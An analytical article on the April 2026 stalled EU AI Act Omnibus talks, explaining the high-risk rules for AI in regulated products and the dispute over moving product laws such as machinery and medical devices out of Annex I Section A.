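# The dispute over sectoral exemptions that stalled the EU AI Act Omnibus talks in April 2026

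## What the AI Act required of AI inside regulated products

On 28 April 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the EU's member state governments, talked for about twelve hours without agreeing on a package of amendments to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Both sides already accepted the best-known part of the package, a postponement of the Act's strictest duties. Oliver Belitz of the law firm Bird & Bird reported for Conventus Law that the talks broke down over AI built into products with their own EU safety laws, such as machinery, medical devices and toys.

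The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans a few practices, imposes few or no duties on most AI, and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of its role in a regulated product. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses such as sorting job applications, scoring credit, marking exams and examining asylum claims. The April dispute concerned only high-risk AI in regulated products. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example.

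### When AI in a product is high-risk

The rule for products is Article 6(1). Its wording, which the Commission's AI Act Service Desk reproduces in the European Commission's *Article 6*, sets two conditions, and a system must meet both:

- The AI is intended as a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, under one of the EU laws listed in Annex I.
- The product, under that law, must undergo a conformity assessment by a third party before anyone sells it or puts it into service.

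AI can be high-risk even if it is supplied separately from the product, as a software update, an add-on or a remote service, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The draft went out for consultation in May 2026.

Under the original Article 3(14), an AI system is a safety component if it performs a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property. A camera system that spots a person inside a robot's work cell and stops the robot has a safety function, because its maker intends it to prevent injury. Software that times the closing of lift doors may be intended only to improve efficiency, but it is still a safety component because it can injure someone when it goes wrong. The European Commission applies the same definition to household heating. AI that tunes the combustion in a gas appliance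 to save energy is a safety component if a fault could cause carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion. AI that only schedules the heating is not, since a fault could at worst leave the house cold or increase the bill. AI that recommends music in a connected toy is not a safety component either, because it has no safety function and its failure would not endanger people or property.

This definition applies only under the AI Act. Some product laws have their own definitions of "safety component", which the Commission considers irrelevant to Article 6(1). A manufacturer may therefore have to assess whether a part is a safety component separately under each law, and could reach different conclusions.

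The third-party condition concerns conformity assessment, the process by which a manufacturer shows that a product meets the law. For simple, low-risk goods, the manufacturer does this alone, under module A. The other procedures involve a notified body, an outside organisation with official authority to test or certify, at the design stage, the production stage or both. For many consumer goods, the question of third-party assessment does not arise. The Commission expects most AI in washing machines, refrigerators, televisions and thermostats to fall outside the high-risk category, usually because it is not a safety component.

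Some product laws, though, give the manufacturer a choice. Under the toy and machinery rules, makers of certain products may use module A if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements. Harmonised standards are European technical standards, and a product that follows them is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover. On a plain reading, the law does not "require" third-party assessment of such a product, because the manufacturer can lawfully avoid it. The European Commission disagrees. It treats mandatory use of standards as equivalent to third-party assessment and holds that the manufacturer's choice of procedure cannot change the classification of the AI. A recital of the 2025 Toy Safety Regulation partly supports this, because the legislators said the same there about toys. I think the Commission's reading stretches the words but fits what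 the legislators have said they meant.

 The practical effect is that more products contain high-risk AI than the wording alone suggests, although their makers can still do the checking themselves.

### The duties that follow

For high-risk AI in most of the products at issue in April, the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) places a set of duties on the provider. That is the company that develops the AI, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. Often it is also the product's manufacturer. The main duties are these:

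- Risk management (Article 9). The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, take measures against them, and keep doing so for as long as the system is in use. It must also test the system before sale against metrics and thresholds that it has fixed in advance.
- Data governance (Article 10). Training and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The provider has to look for biases that could endanger people or lead to unlawful discrimination.
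- Documentation and instructions (Articles 11 and 13). A technical file must exist before the system goes on sale, and the provider must keep it for ten years. The instructions for use have to state how accurate the system is and which known circumstances could make it dangerous.
- Logging (Article 12). The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life.
- Human oversight (Article 14). The people in charge of the system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and bring it to a safe stop.
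- Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15). This includes resistance to attacks peculiar to AI, such as tampering with the training data.
- Quality management (Article 17). The provider needs written policies and procedures on thirteen matters, from design control to the reporting of serious incidents.

The provider must also put the system through a conformity assessment, draw up an EU declaration of conformity and affix the CE marking, which indicates that a product meets EU requirements.

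The legislators expected manufacturers to be doing some of this already under product law. Article 11(2) therefore calls for a single technical file that serves both laws, and Articles 8(2), 9(10) and 17(3) let manufacturers fold the AI duties into their existing testing, risk management and quality procedures. These clauses reduce the paperwork without removing any of the duties.

### Section A and Section B

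Annex I lists laws, and a product's position depends on which law governs it. Section A of the original annex had twelve entries, covering:

- machinery
- toys
- recreational craft and personal watercraft
- lifts
- equipment for potentially explosive atmospheres
- radio equipment
- pressure equipment
- cableway installations
- personal protective equipment
- appliances burning gaseous fuels
- medical devices
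- in vitro diagnostic medical devices, such as laboratory tests on blood samples

All twelve follow the New Legislative Framework, a common EU template for product law that dates from 2008. The AI Act follows it too, so the same assessments, notified bodies and CE marking can cover its requirements. A manufacturer of a Section A product that contains high-risk AI must comply with both the product law and the AI Act.

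Section B listed eight laws. Two cover the approval and general safety of motor vehicles and their trailers. Four others cover two- and three-wheelers, agricultural and forestry vehicles, marine equipment and the rail system. The last two cover aviation security and civil aviation generally, the latter only as far as it deals with drones and their parts.

Under the original Article 2(2), only a few provisions of the AI Act applied to high-risk AI in Section B products. These were Article 6(1), which classified the AI as high-risk, Articles 102 to 109, and Article 112, on periodic reviews of the Act. Article 57, on regulatory sandboxes (schemes for testing AI under an authority's supervision), would apply only once the product law had incorporated the high-risk requirements.

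The AI Act applies to products under the eight Section B laws mainly through Articles 102 to 109, each of which amends one of those laws. The amendments require the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under these laws. The requirements are supposed to reach manufacturers indirectly, through those rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) states in its recitals that the Section B laws will incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course", without giving a date.

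A car's lane assistance is also among the Commission's examples of a safety component. If third-party assessment is mandatory for both the car and the robot cell, both AI systems are high-risk under Article 6(1). Under the original Act, the provider of the robot's AI would have to meet the duties in the list above directly, while the carmaker would wait for the Commission to write AI requirements into vehicle law.

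Both motor vehicle laws had been in Section B since the Act's adoption in 2024, so carmakers already had the exemption that Parliament wanted to give other products by moving them there. Several press reports of the April talks nevertheless listed "connected cars" among the products in dispute, as did Casovan's *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, a commentary for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Only the machinery law changed section in the end, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* shows.

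### The AI Omnibus and the late standards

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the amendments now known as the AI Omnibus. According to the Commission, it had first run a public consultation, issued a call for evidence, held a "reality check" with companies and other interested parties, and consulted a panel of small and medium-sized firms. The central proposal was to delay the high-risk duties, mainly because the harmonised standards were not ready.

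The duties are hard to apply without standards. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy", a phrase of little use to an engineer without an accepted way to measure accuracy and an accepted threshold. A company may comply without a standard, but then it has to show for itself that it has done enough.

The recitals to the final European Parliament and Council regulation state that the standards were late but do not explain why. Two provisions of the AI Act suggest possible reasons. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness, so legislators imposed those requirements before it was settled how to measure compliance. Article 40 requires the AI standards to be consistent with the standards under the Annex I product laws, so the people drafting them must take account of a great deal of existing material.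 Both would slow the work, though neither proves what delayed it.

Standards were missing, and many member states were also slow to set up the authorities and assessment arrangements that the Act requires. The Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline under Article 6(5) to publish guidelines on what counts as high-risk. The draft came out three months after the deadline, too late for the April talks.

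The Commission originally proposed that the duties begin six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, with final dates in case that confirmation never came. Parliament and the Council both rejected this arrangement as too uncertain and made the final dates fixed start dates instead.

| High-risk AI | Original start of duties | Agreed new start |
|---|---|---|
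| Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The package also included a ban on AI "nudification" tools, a grace period for marking AI-generated content, softer rules on staff training in AI and relief for smaller companies.

On the day in November when it proposed the AI Omnibus, the Commission also proposed a separate Data Omnibus, which would amend the General Data Protection Regulation and several other digital laws. Some reports confused the two. Casovan, for instance, listed the "acceptable use of personal data for training" among the matters at stake in April. That question belongs to the Data Omnibus, on which the member states agreed their position only on 21 October 2026 (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The confusion is understandable because the AI Omnibus did contain one provision on personal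 data, which let more companies process sensitive data to find and correct bias in their systems.

### How a trilogue works

The Commission proposes EU laws, but under the ordinary procedure Parliament and the Council must both adopt the same text. Each first settles its own position, which the Council did for the AI Omnibus on 13 March 2026 and Parliament did on 26 March, by 569 votes to 45. Their negotiators then meet the Commission in private, in a trilogue, to work out a common version. The member state holding the Council's rotating presidency negotiates for the governments. Cyprus held the presidency in the first half of 2026, and how far it could compromise depended on a mandate from Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors to the EU.

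A trilogue deal is provisional until Parliament votes on the text and the Council approves Parliament's version, the route the Council of the European Union (2024) described for the original AI Act. The negotiators eventually reached a deal on 7 May, but the regulation did not appear in the Official Journal until 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to begin.

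The 2 August 2026 deadline did not apply to the products in dispute. Even if the AI Omnibus had failed, makers of machines and medical devices would have had until August 2027. Companies with Annex III systems, such as recruitment or credit-scoring software, had the most to lose from a delay in the talks, and nobody was contesting the new date for those systems. But in trilogues nothing is agreed until everything is agreed, as Belitz noted for Conventus Law, and Parliament had a mandate to move product laws out of Section A.

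## The case for exempting products with their own safety laws

Parliament wanted to move all twelve product laws in Section A to Section B, which would put machinery, toys and medical devices in the same part of the annex as cars. It gave its reasons in a new recital, number 23a in the committee report (European Parliament, 2026). It argued that applying the AI Act alongside a product law may cause "overlaps of requirements and unnecessary administrative burden". These overlaps could leave companies unsure of the law, raise their costs and put them at a competitive disadvantage, "without providing additional benefits for the protection of health, safety or fundamental rights".

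Most of the case depends on whether the AI Act adds any protection to products that already have their own safety laws. If it adds some, that protection has to be weighed against its cost, but if it adds none, any cost is too high. Parliament wrote only that the Act could add none, and it cited no study showing that this happens.

### What amendment 44 would have done

The number 44 comes from IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* (2026), a Portuguese institute's summary of the text that Parliament adopted in plenary. In the committee report, which has different numbers, amendment 81 deletes Section A and amendment 82 adds its laws to Section B. The added list has thirteen entries because machinery appears twice, under the 2006 directive and under the 2023 regulation that replaces it.

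Amendment 27 then extended to the whole of Annex I the short list of AI Act provisions that had applied to Section B products. On their own, these changes would have left robots where cars already were, high-risk in name but with no detailed AI requirements until the Commission wrote some. Parliament tried to close that gap with amendment 75, which consists of twelve nearly identical articles, one for each product law. Each would have worked like this:

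- The "relevant" requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act would count as essential health and safety requirements under the product law. These are Articles 8 to 15, which run from risk management to cybersecurity.
- The Commission could amend the product law's essential requirements by delegated act, to keep up with technical progress or new risks.
- When it did so for high-risk AI, or wrote common specifications (its own technical rules, a fallback where standards are missing), it would have to take the AI Act's requirements into account. It could not go beyond them.

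Under the original AI Act, the provider of a camera system that stops a robot when someone enters its work cell, for example, must comply with both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. Under amendment 75, the provider would have had to comply only with the Machinery Regulation, but the AI Act's requirements on matters such as logging and human oversight would have applied through that regulation. Machinery law would have supplied the assessment procedure for both sets of requirements, under a clause that had no equivalent for carmakers.

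The strongest version of this position keeps the requirements and removes only the second law. Parliament even presented amendment 75 as a way to "safeguard the horizontal nature" of the AI Act, meaning its application across all sectors. It also wanted the Commission to consult authorities, notified bodies, civil society and industry before adopting any of the delegated acts.

However, Parliament did not specify who would decide which requirements were "relevant". Its clause also left out Section 3 of the same chapter, which includes the provider's duty to run a quality management system.

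Cyprus, which held the Council presidency, took a much harsher view of the transfer. It wrote in a Council note of 17 April to the member states' ambassadors that the sectors would be "largely exempted from the high-risk rules" for the foreseeable future. That is a fair description of what happened to cars, but it fits amendment 75 less well. Under that amendment, the main requirements would have applied through product law without any further act, unless the word "relevant" was interpreted very narrowly.

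### A narrower idea of a safety component

Parliament also wanted fewer AI systems to count as high-risk. Its amendments 34 and 35 (rows 64t to 64w of the table in the presidency's note) would have narrowed what counts as a safety component under Article 6. Because Article 6(1) applies to products in both sections, this would have reduced the number of high-risk systems even if Section A had stayed as it was. The presidency put the amendments and the transfer on the agenda for 28 April as one topic, although either could have passed without the other.

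Amendment 34 would treat AI as a safety component only if its functioning is necessary for the product, or the AI itself, to comply with EU safety requirements. Amendment 35 lists functions that are not safety functions, including user assistance, performance optimisation, automation and convenience. These are excluded only if their failure "would not directly create risks to health or safety".

The robot's camera system would still be a safety component if the robot relies on it to meet the safety rules. The AI that tunes combustion in a gas appliance is a harder case. Amendment 35 would not take it out of the high-risk category, since a fault could directly endanger people by producing carbon monoxide. Amendment 34 might, if the appliance has a separate cut-off that satisfies the safety requirements by itself. The appliance would then comply with or without the AI, and a system whose faults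 could poison someone would no longer be high-risk. Parliament's supporters could answer that the cut-off protects people in such an appliance, so the law should concentrate on it.

### What the March votes show

The two committees in charge, Internal Market and Civil Liberties, approved the report on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted in European Parliament*. The plenary approved it on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions.

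Both votes were on the whole package, so a member who wanted the fixed start dates, the ban on nudification tools or the relief for mid-sized companies also had to accept the transfer. The co-rapporteurs, Arba Kokalari and Michael McNamara, gave the transfer little publicity. In the explanatory statement to their report, they called the postponement "a central part" of the omnibus and listed further adjustments on AI literacy, bias detection, notified bodies, cybersecurity and sandboxes, but did not mention moving twelve product laws.

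The majority therefore shows that few members thought the transfer bad enough to vote down the package, but not how many wanted it. *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* (Bracy, 2026) reported that Brando Benifei, an Italian member who negotiated on the file for Parliament, publicly opposed a complete transfer. The votes still gave Parliament's negotiators a formal mandate, which Kokalari relied on after the talks failed.

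Parliament also described the purpose in two ways that do not quite match. In the recital, it promised a simpler route to the same protection. In *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, Parliament's official summary of the plenary vote, members argue that AI Act obligations "can be less stringent" for products that already have sectoral laws. Supporters of the transfer sometimes wanted to move requirements into another law and sometimes wanted to make them lighter, which is a different reform.

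### Kokalari and the European People's Party

Kokalari belongs to the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest group in Parliament, with 185 members. On the morning of the committee vote, the group published its case in *Make it easier for EU companies to develop and use AI* (2026). "Bureaucracy and duplicative rules are not good for people or businesses," Kokalari said there. The group wanted existing industry rules to apply, so that a company would have "one clear framework" for each product. Axel Voss, its negotiator in the Civil Liberties committee, said the aim was "fewer overlapping rules and lower costs for companies".

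Kokalari also argued that overly strict or unclear rules could keep safe and useful AI functions off the market, because a manufacturer can usually sell a machine without them. "We should not treat low-risk AI like high-risk AI," Kokalari said. This argument had some force in March 2026, when the Commission's guidelines on high-risk AI were overdue and a cautious company could not be sure whether its product counted as high-risk.

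But the worry about low-risk AI is a reason to draw the line more clearly, which amendments 34 and 35 attempted and late guidelines might also have done. It is a weak reason to move the laws, because the transfer would have covered every high-risk system in the twelve product groups, including those everybody agrees are dangerous when they fail. Kokalari needed the argument about overlapping rules to justify transferring those systems.

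Kokalari's position did not soften after the April talks. Kokalari told reporters that the Council "needs to show that they are serious about cutting bureaucracy" and that Parliament had voted for a strong mandate to simplify the Act.

### Germany moves from common definitions to an exemption

Germany pushed harder for relief than any other government, but it did not begin by asking for an exemption. Its position paper of 23 October 2025 covered several digital laws. On the AI Act, it asked for a one-year delay for both Annex I and Annex III and the deletion of the human rights impact assessment for high-risk systems, according to heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*. It also asked for consistent terms, complaining that the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation define some of the same terms differently, including those for placing on the market and necessary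 safety measures. Table.Media's *Digital omnibus* (2025) summed up the main demands as more clarity, less overlap and harmonised legislation.

Common definitions would have addressed part of the complaint about double regulation while leaving both laws in force. A manufacturer would have had to work out only once whether a part is a safety component. Heise online reported no German request at that stage to remove any product law from Section A.

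Germany's written comments in the Council were also cautious. The Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects replies from 21 member states, which were due by 26 February. In its reply, Germany called its views "preliminary", said it was still examining the proposal, and referred back to the October paper and to comments it had sent on 16 January. Ireland's reply mentions a German idea to give member states longer to set up their supervisory structures. About two weeks after the deadline, the Council adopted a negotiating mandate that kept Section A.

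Chancellor Friedrich Merz went much further on 19 April, when he opened the Hannover Messe, Germany's large industrial fair. He promised to ease the burden of EU rules on AI and, where possible, "to exempt industrial AI from the current regulatory straightjacket", as Reuters' *Germany’s Merz says industrial AI needs less stringent EU regulation* (2026) reported. His reasons were that AI would raise efficiency and productivity, use resources better and, "above all", reduce costs. Heise online's *Chancellor Merz* described the speech as meeting demands from industry.

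The AI Act has no category called "industrial AI", and the term does not match Section A. Merz contrasted industrial uses with consumer uses, which in his view need less freedom. A production robot is industrial, but Parliament's amendment also covered consumer products such as toys and home gas boilers. Taken literally, his speech supports moving some of the twelve laws, most clearly the one on machinery, but gives no reason to move the rest.

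The speech also came late, after the presidency had noted, at a Council meeting on 1 April and again from written replies, that there was no support among the member states for moving every law. Four days after the speech, Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported that the member states had rejected any weakening of the rules on industrial AI. Merz, who leads the EU's largest economy, had backed Parliament's negotiators but could not bring them a Council majority.

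### What industry argued

Companies complained most often about being regulated twice for the same risk. Bracy quotes a spokesperson for Siemens, the German engineering group, who told Politico that the reform had to deliver on the promise of "stopping double regulation". The *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus*, published by the European machine tool association CECIMO and other groups, described companies caught in "a double or even triple layer of regulation". Its examples were machinery makers who build AI into safety functions and medical technology companies with AI-enabled devices. The signatories argued that these products already had strong oversight under their own laws but still became high-risk under the AI Act.

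The third layer may be cybersecurity. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements, and Article 15 of the AI Act sets its own for high-risk AI. Parliament addressed this overlap separately, proposing that a system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act should count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, as far as the manufacturer's declaration covers it. That proposal doesn't move any law between sections, which suggests that at least some duplication can be fixed with a smaller change than the transfer.

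DIGITALEUROPE, a Brussels association whose members include 120 corporations and 43 national trade bodies, complained of "double conformity assessment" in *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement of 7 May. Taken literally, the phrase overstates the problem, since the AI Act lets a manufacturer use one technical file and the product law's own assessment procedure for both sets of requirements. The complaint is sounder when applied to preparing that file, because someone has to compare two legal texts with different definitions, decide which requirements coincide, and be ready to defend the answer to an inspector. DIGITALEUROPE's director general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, put the avoidable cost across the economy at up to €31 billion.

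#### Who knows the product

Supporters also held that the people who regulate a product understand its dangers better than lawmakers drafting a general law on AI. For example, how accurate a robot's camera must be depends on how fast the arm moves, how quickly it can stop and how close people work to it. Machinery specialists have long experience with such questions, and on this view a general requirement of "an appropriate level of accuracy" adds nothing to what they know.

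The most developed version of this argument concerned cars. Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry association, maintained that EU vehicle approval law and the technical regulations of the UN Economic Commission for Europe already cover all relevant aspects of high-risk AI in vehicles, especially in automated driving and driver assistance. DIHK, the umbrella body of the German chambers of industry and commerce, wanted a general rule that sectoral law prevails where it conflicts with the AI Act.

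The argument is good on rules but weaker on regulators, because the sectoral authorities would keep their role under Section A. Both the Commission's proposal and Parliament's version state that these authorities remain responsible for supervising AI in Annex I products. The same inspector could visit the same factory whichever section listed the machinery law, but would apply different rules.

Product experts do not always understand AI. A specialist in machine presses and safety guards, for example, may never have examined training data. Amendment 75 took account of this by importing the AI Act's requirements into product law, which suggests that the product laws did not already contain everything they needed.

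#### Too few people to do the checking

There are also too few people to do the compliance work. An outside body that certifies machines or medical devices needs a separate designation under the AI Act before it can assess high-risk AI in them. The Commission's original proposal would have given existing bodies 18 months to apply and let them use a single application and assessment procedure where the product law provides for one. Parliament deleted those provisions, which had little purpose once Section A was removed. In the four-column table, the rows on the single application are marked as dependent on the final agreement on Annex I.

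Medical device makers had recently faced such a capacity shortage. BVMed, the German medical technology association, recalled in *Simplification* (2025) that the Medical Device Regulation had needed far more time than planned and that legislators had extended its deadlines several times. It warned that if the AI Act ran into the same problems, failures in the approval system could remove many safe, established devices from the EU market and leave patients without them.

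The shortage affects engineers too, especially in small companies, where the person who improves a product often also documents it. DIGITALEUROPE states that 95% of Europe's medical technology companies are small or medium-sized firms or growing innovators. Meeting a second set of requirements leaves these firms less time to work on their devices.

BDI, the main federation of German industry, proposed another way to spare companies the wait for a notified body. In its *Digital Omnibus on AI*, it asked for the internal control procedure under Article 43(3), in which manufacturers check their own products, to stay free of opt-outs.

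The shortage of certifiers is a serious practical problem, but it is at least as good a reason for a delay as for an exemption, and both sides had already agreed to a delay. The transfer would also have solved only part of the problem. It would have spared certifiers the second designation, but they would still have needed staff who can judge an AI system against Articles 8 to 15, because amendment 75 made those requirements part of every product law.

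#### An industry Europe does not want to lose

The last argument was that rules that slow AI in machines do more damage in Europe than they would elsewhere. Bitkom warned in June 2025 that the burden would fall most heavily on sectors where Europe has long-standing advantages, and named automotive, machinery and medical equipment. DIGITALEUROPE pointed out that Europe attracts less than 10% of global investment in AI and that its main opportunity lies in industrial sectors. On this view, Europe has largely lost the contest to build the biggest general models, but it still makes many of the machines that AI will be built into.

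BDI connected this with security as well as growth. Its *AI Act Omnibus* (2026), written after the May agreement, presented industrial AI as a matter of resilience and technological sovereignty, meaning the ability to manage without foreign suppliers. BDI had written in its earlier paper that industrial AI "must be viewed as an opportunity, not a risk".

An AI system can be both valuable to industry and high-risk. The AI Act classifies the robot's camera system as high-risk because of what happens when it fails, regardless of its value to the factory. The competitiveness argument explains why duplication would be especially expensive for Europe, but it doesn't establish that there is any. A manufacturer with a strong export business has as much reason as any other to prevent accidents. If the AI Act's duties do prevent some, Europe's large share of the world's machinery also makes those duties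 more valuable.

### Who wanted which laws moved

Supporters agreed more on the problem than on the solution. Parliament's amendment covered all twelve laws, including those on cableways and pleasure boats. DIGITALEUROPE also argued for a broad transfer. In December 2025, the Commission had proposed moving medical devices and in vitro diagnostics to Section B as part of a separate health package. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (February 2026) called this "a clear precedent" for other products with similar difficulties.

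The proposal was a limited precedent, because neither Parliament nor the Council had adopted it and DIGITALEUROPE itself attributed it to "sustained industry advocacy". But the Commission, which had proposed the AI Act, was now willing to take devices that can kill a patient out of Section A, so it could hardly argue that lifts or pressure equipment had to stay there on principle.

DIGITALEUROPE disagreed with Parliament's tactic of negotiating the delay and the substance together. It wanted legislators to settle the delay first, arguing that they could not resolve the difficult questions properly under pressure to "adopt now or lose the delay". When the April talks failed, Bonefeld-Dahl nevertheless welcomed the extra time as "another opportunity to get the AI Act right".

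The medical technology companies had started with more modest demands. In October 2025 BVMed asked for at least 24 more months and for urgent clarity on how the AI Act applies to medical devices. DIHK's proposal that sectoral law take precedence where the two conflict was also milder than the transfer, because the AI Act would have continued to apply everywhere else.

Not everyone agreed that Section B would spare manufacturers extra rules. Vehicle law had been in Section B from the start, yet Bitkom saw "a particularly pressing risk of double regulation" for carmakers because the Commission was still supposed to add AI requirements to rules that Bitkom considered complete. After the May agreement, Voss made a similar case in the EPP Group's *Agreement reached simpler AI rules and stronger safeguards*, calling for "generally avoiding any additional requirements for AI in sector-specific legislation"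 and arguing that they would create duplicate structures again. That is difficult to reconcile with amendment 75, which Parliament had offered as the guarantee that protection would survive the move to Section B. Unless product laws take in the AI requirements, Section B removes manufacturers' duties rather than moving them to another law.

The machinery makers had the narrowest demand and held to it most firmly. VDMA, the German machinery association, wanted the Machinery Regulation moved to Section B and believed this change alone could achieve the omnibus's purpose. It was unhappy with the complicated provisions negotiators were adding instead. If legislators could not agree on a real simplification, VDMA recommended keeping the original rules, because a halfway solution might create even more confusion.

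## The case for keeping products under one set of AI rules

The Council did not deny that complying with two laws at once is a burden, but it disagreed with Parliament about the remedy. Its mandate of 13 March left all twelve product laws in Section A and would instead require the Commission to publish guidance that helps makers of these products meet the high-risk requirements "in a manner that minimises compliance burden". The quotation is from the Council's press release on the mandate, *Council Agrees Position to Streamline Rules on Artificial Intelligence*.

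Cyprus added the guidance only in its third compromise text, which it explained to the other governments in the Council of the EU's *Explanatory note on the third compromise text* (2026), a week before the ambassadors approved the mandate. The same text let the outside bodies that certify products seek designation under the AI Act and a product law through one "unified" procedure. They could also skip parts of the AI Act's check on quality management when they assessed a Section A product.

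Guidance can explain to manufacturers how to write one risk file that satisfies both laws, but it cannot remove requirements, so this mandate offered little to companies that wanted fewer duties rather than clearer ones. The Commission had also recently missed its deadline for the guidelines on high-risk AI, so companies had reason to doubt that the new guidance would arrive in time.

After Parliament's vote, the presidency responded directly to the demand for a transfer in its note of 17 April, the Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026). It wrote that there was "no support in the Council" for such a "radical change in the regulatory architecture" of the AI Act. It expected the transfer to leave whole sectors largely exempt. It also expected supervision to become inconsistent, which would fragment the law and leave companies less sure of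 it. Parliament had also promised legal certainty, but thought it would come from having one law per product rather than, as the Council believed, one AI law for all products.

The Council's refusal applied only to moving all of the laws, so it was narrower than the phrase about architecture suggests. In the same note, the presidency asked the ambassadors whether they could accept moving some of them, such as the one on machinery, if a compromise package was not enough for Parliament.

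### Which governments said what

The Council of the European Union collected written comments in February, before Parliament's vote, and their general remarks are mostly about timing. Denmark wrote that a "targeted extension of deadlines should remain the main objective of the omnibus" and wanted the Commission's guidance at least six months before the high-risk rules apply. Finland opposed anything that could complicate and delay the package, although its example was the proposed new bans, not product law. Ireland asked for fixed dates. All three had reasons to keep the package small, but those reasons count only indirectly against a transfer.

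Denmark, Slovenia and Spain opposed the transfer in *Simplification Without Deregulation*, an undated non-paper (an informal position paper for other negotiators). They also opposed a broad clause under which a company would satisfy the AI Act whenever a product law pursued "the same objectives". Germany wanted something close to that clause. DIGITALEUROPE's *Q&A* (2026), a 9 April reply to critics of the transfer, describes German proposals to give sectoral rules precedence over the AI Act where the two overlap.

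The three governments answered that two laws can share a purpose, such as product safety, and still require very different things. Only one of them, for example, may require the manufacturer to examine its training data. The governments expected that without a test of equivalence, national authorities would disagree and companies would look for the least demanding route. They offered to support narrower changes, including joint guidelines, a single application and assessment process, and "bridge standards" that would show where the AI Act adds to a product law. The presidency's note of 17 April included bridge standards among its options, in nearly the same words.

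DIGITALEUROPE disputed the idea that most governments were neutral or opposed. It reported that France and the Czech Republic were still reviewing their positions, and that economy ministries in France, Italy, Spain, Sweden, Finland and Poland had shown openness "to the merger or to related simplification approaches". That description is broad enough to cover a ministry that only wanted better guidance. A ministry's openness also didn't guarantee its government's vote, since Spain was one of the three countries that wrote the non-paper.

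### The Commission's divided position

Casovan reported that the Commission did not support Parliament's change either. The fullest account of the Commission's reasons before the talks comes from DIGITALEUROPE, which opposed its position. According to that account, the Commission argued that legislators had deliberately designed the AI Act to work across sectors, and that putting AI requirements into separate product laws would produce inconsistent standards and weaken the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the most general AI models. The AI Office argued that Article 8, which lets a manufacturer include its AI paperwork in its existing files, already made the AI Act compatible with product law.

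DIGITALEUROPE replied, fairly, that national authorities supervise AI in products and that the AI Office's role across sectors is mainly for general-purpose models. The Office was never going to inspect robots, so moving the machinery law would not reduce its oversight of them.

The Commission had created a bigger difficulty for itself in December 2025, when it proposed moving the two medical device laws to Section B. Laura Caroli had worked on the original AI Act as an adviser to Brando Benifei. In *The Pandora box is officially open*, she recalls warning former colleagues that if the Commission's health department got its way on medical devices, its industry department might want the same for machinery, lifts and toys. Some thought this alarmist, but soon afterwards she began to hear that machinery might follow.

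The Commission never withdrew the medical device proposal. It said in a statement for the Council's minutes that the May agreement was "coherent" with the proposal and did not affect it (Council of the EU, *Adoption of the legislative act*, 2026).

### Doubts among Parliament's own negotiators

As co-rapporteur, Michael McNamara had to defend a mandate that included the transfer. In an interview with Tech Policy Press, quoted in The Next Web's *EU and Parliament fail to agree on AI Act changes* (2026), he acknowledged that overlapping rules can be hard to manage, but said that moving AI governance into sectoral laws could be "deregulatory rather than simplifying".

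McNamara is an independent from Ireland who sits with the liberal Renew group. Caroli reported that Svenja Hahn, Renew's negotiator in the Internal Market committee, had proposed moving the laws, as had Kokalari and Axel Voss for the EPP. McNamara therefore disagreed with colleagues in Renew as well as with Kokalari.

In *Legislating in the age of AI*, an article for the Irish magazine eolas, McNamara took a similar view of omnibus laws in general. McNamara wrote that simplification is often "no more than an attempt to erode protections" and that the changes tend to rest on business concerns instead of impact assessments. The article treats the ban on nudification tools as the main achievement of Parliament's text and does not discuss the product laws.

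### Risks that product laws leave out

Opponents of the exemptions mainly argued that AI fails in ways the product laws do not address. TÜV AI.Lab, which belongs to Germany's TÜV testing companies, tried to test this claim by reading the twelve laws for its *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026). It found AI-specific requirements only in the machinery law, and only a few there. It concluded that taking these sectors out of the AI Act would amount to deregulation.

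The count is useful but inconclusive, because a law can protect people from a machine without mentioning AI. A rule that lift doors must not crush anyone applies whatever software closes them. The critics therefore had to show what a general safety rule would not cover.

Denmark, Slovenia and Spain attempted this for quality management. They set the Machinery Regulation beside the AI Act, and these are some of the differences they found:

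| Matter | Machinery Regulation | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance | No specific rule | Covers the whole life of the data |
| Monitoring after sale | A register of complaints | A monitoring system |
| Serious incidents | Immediate corrective action | Corrective action plus procedures for reporting |
| Quality control | Manufacturing | Development of the AI |

The difference in quality control matters most. Suppose a robot's safety camera was trained only on pictures of people standing up. The factory could build ten thousand cameras without a manufacturing defect, and every one might still overlook a crouching worker. Checks on production would not find the fault, because it was there before production began, but checks on how the company chose and tested its training data might find it.

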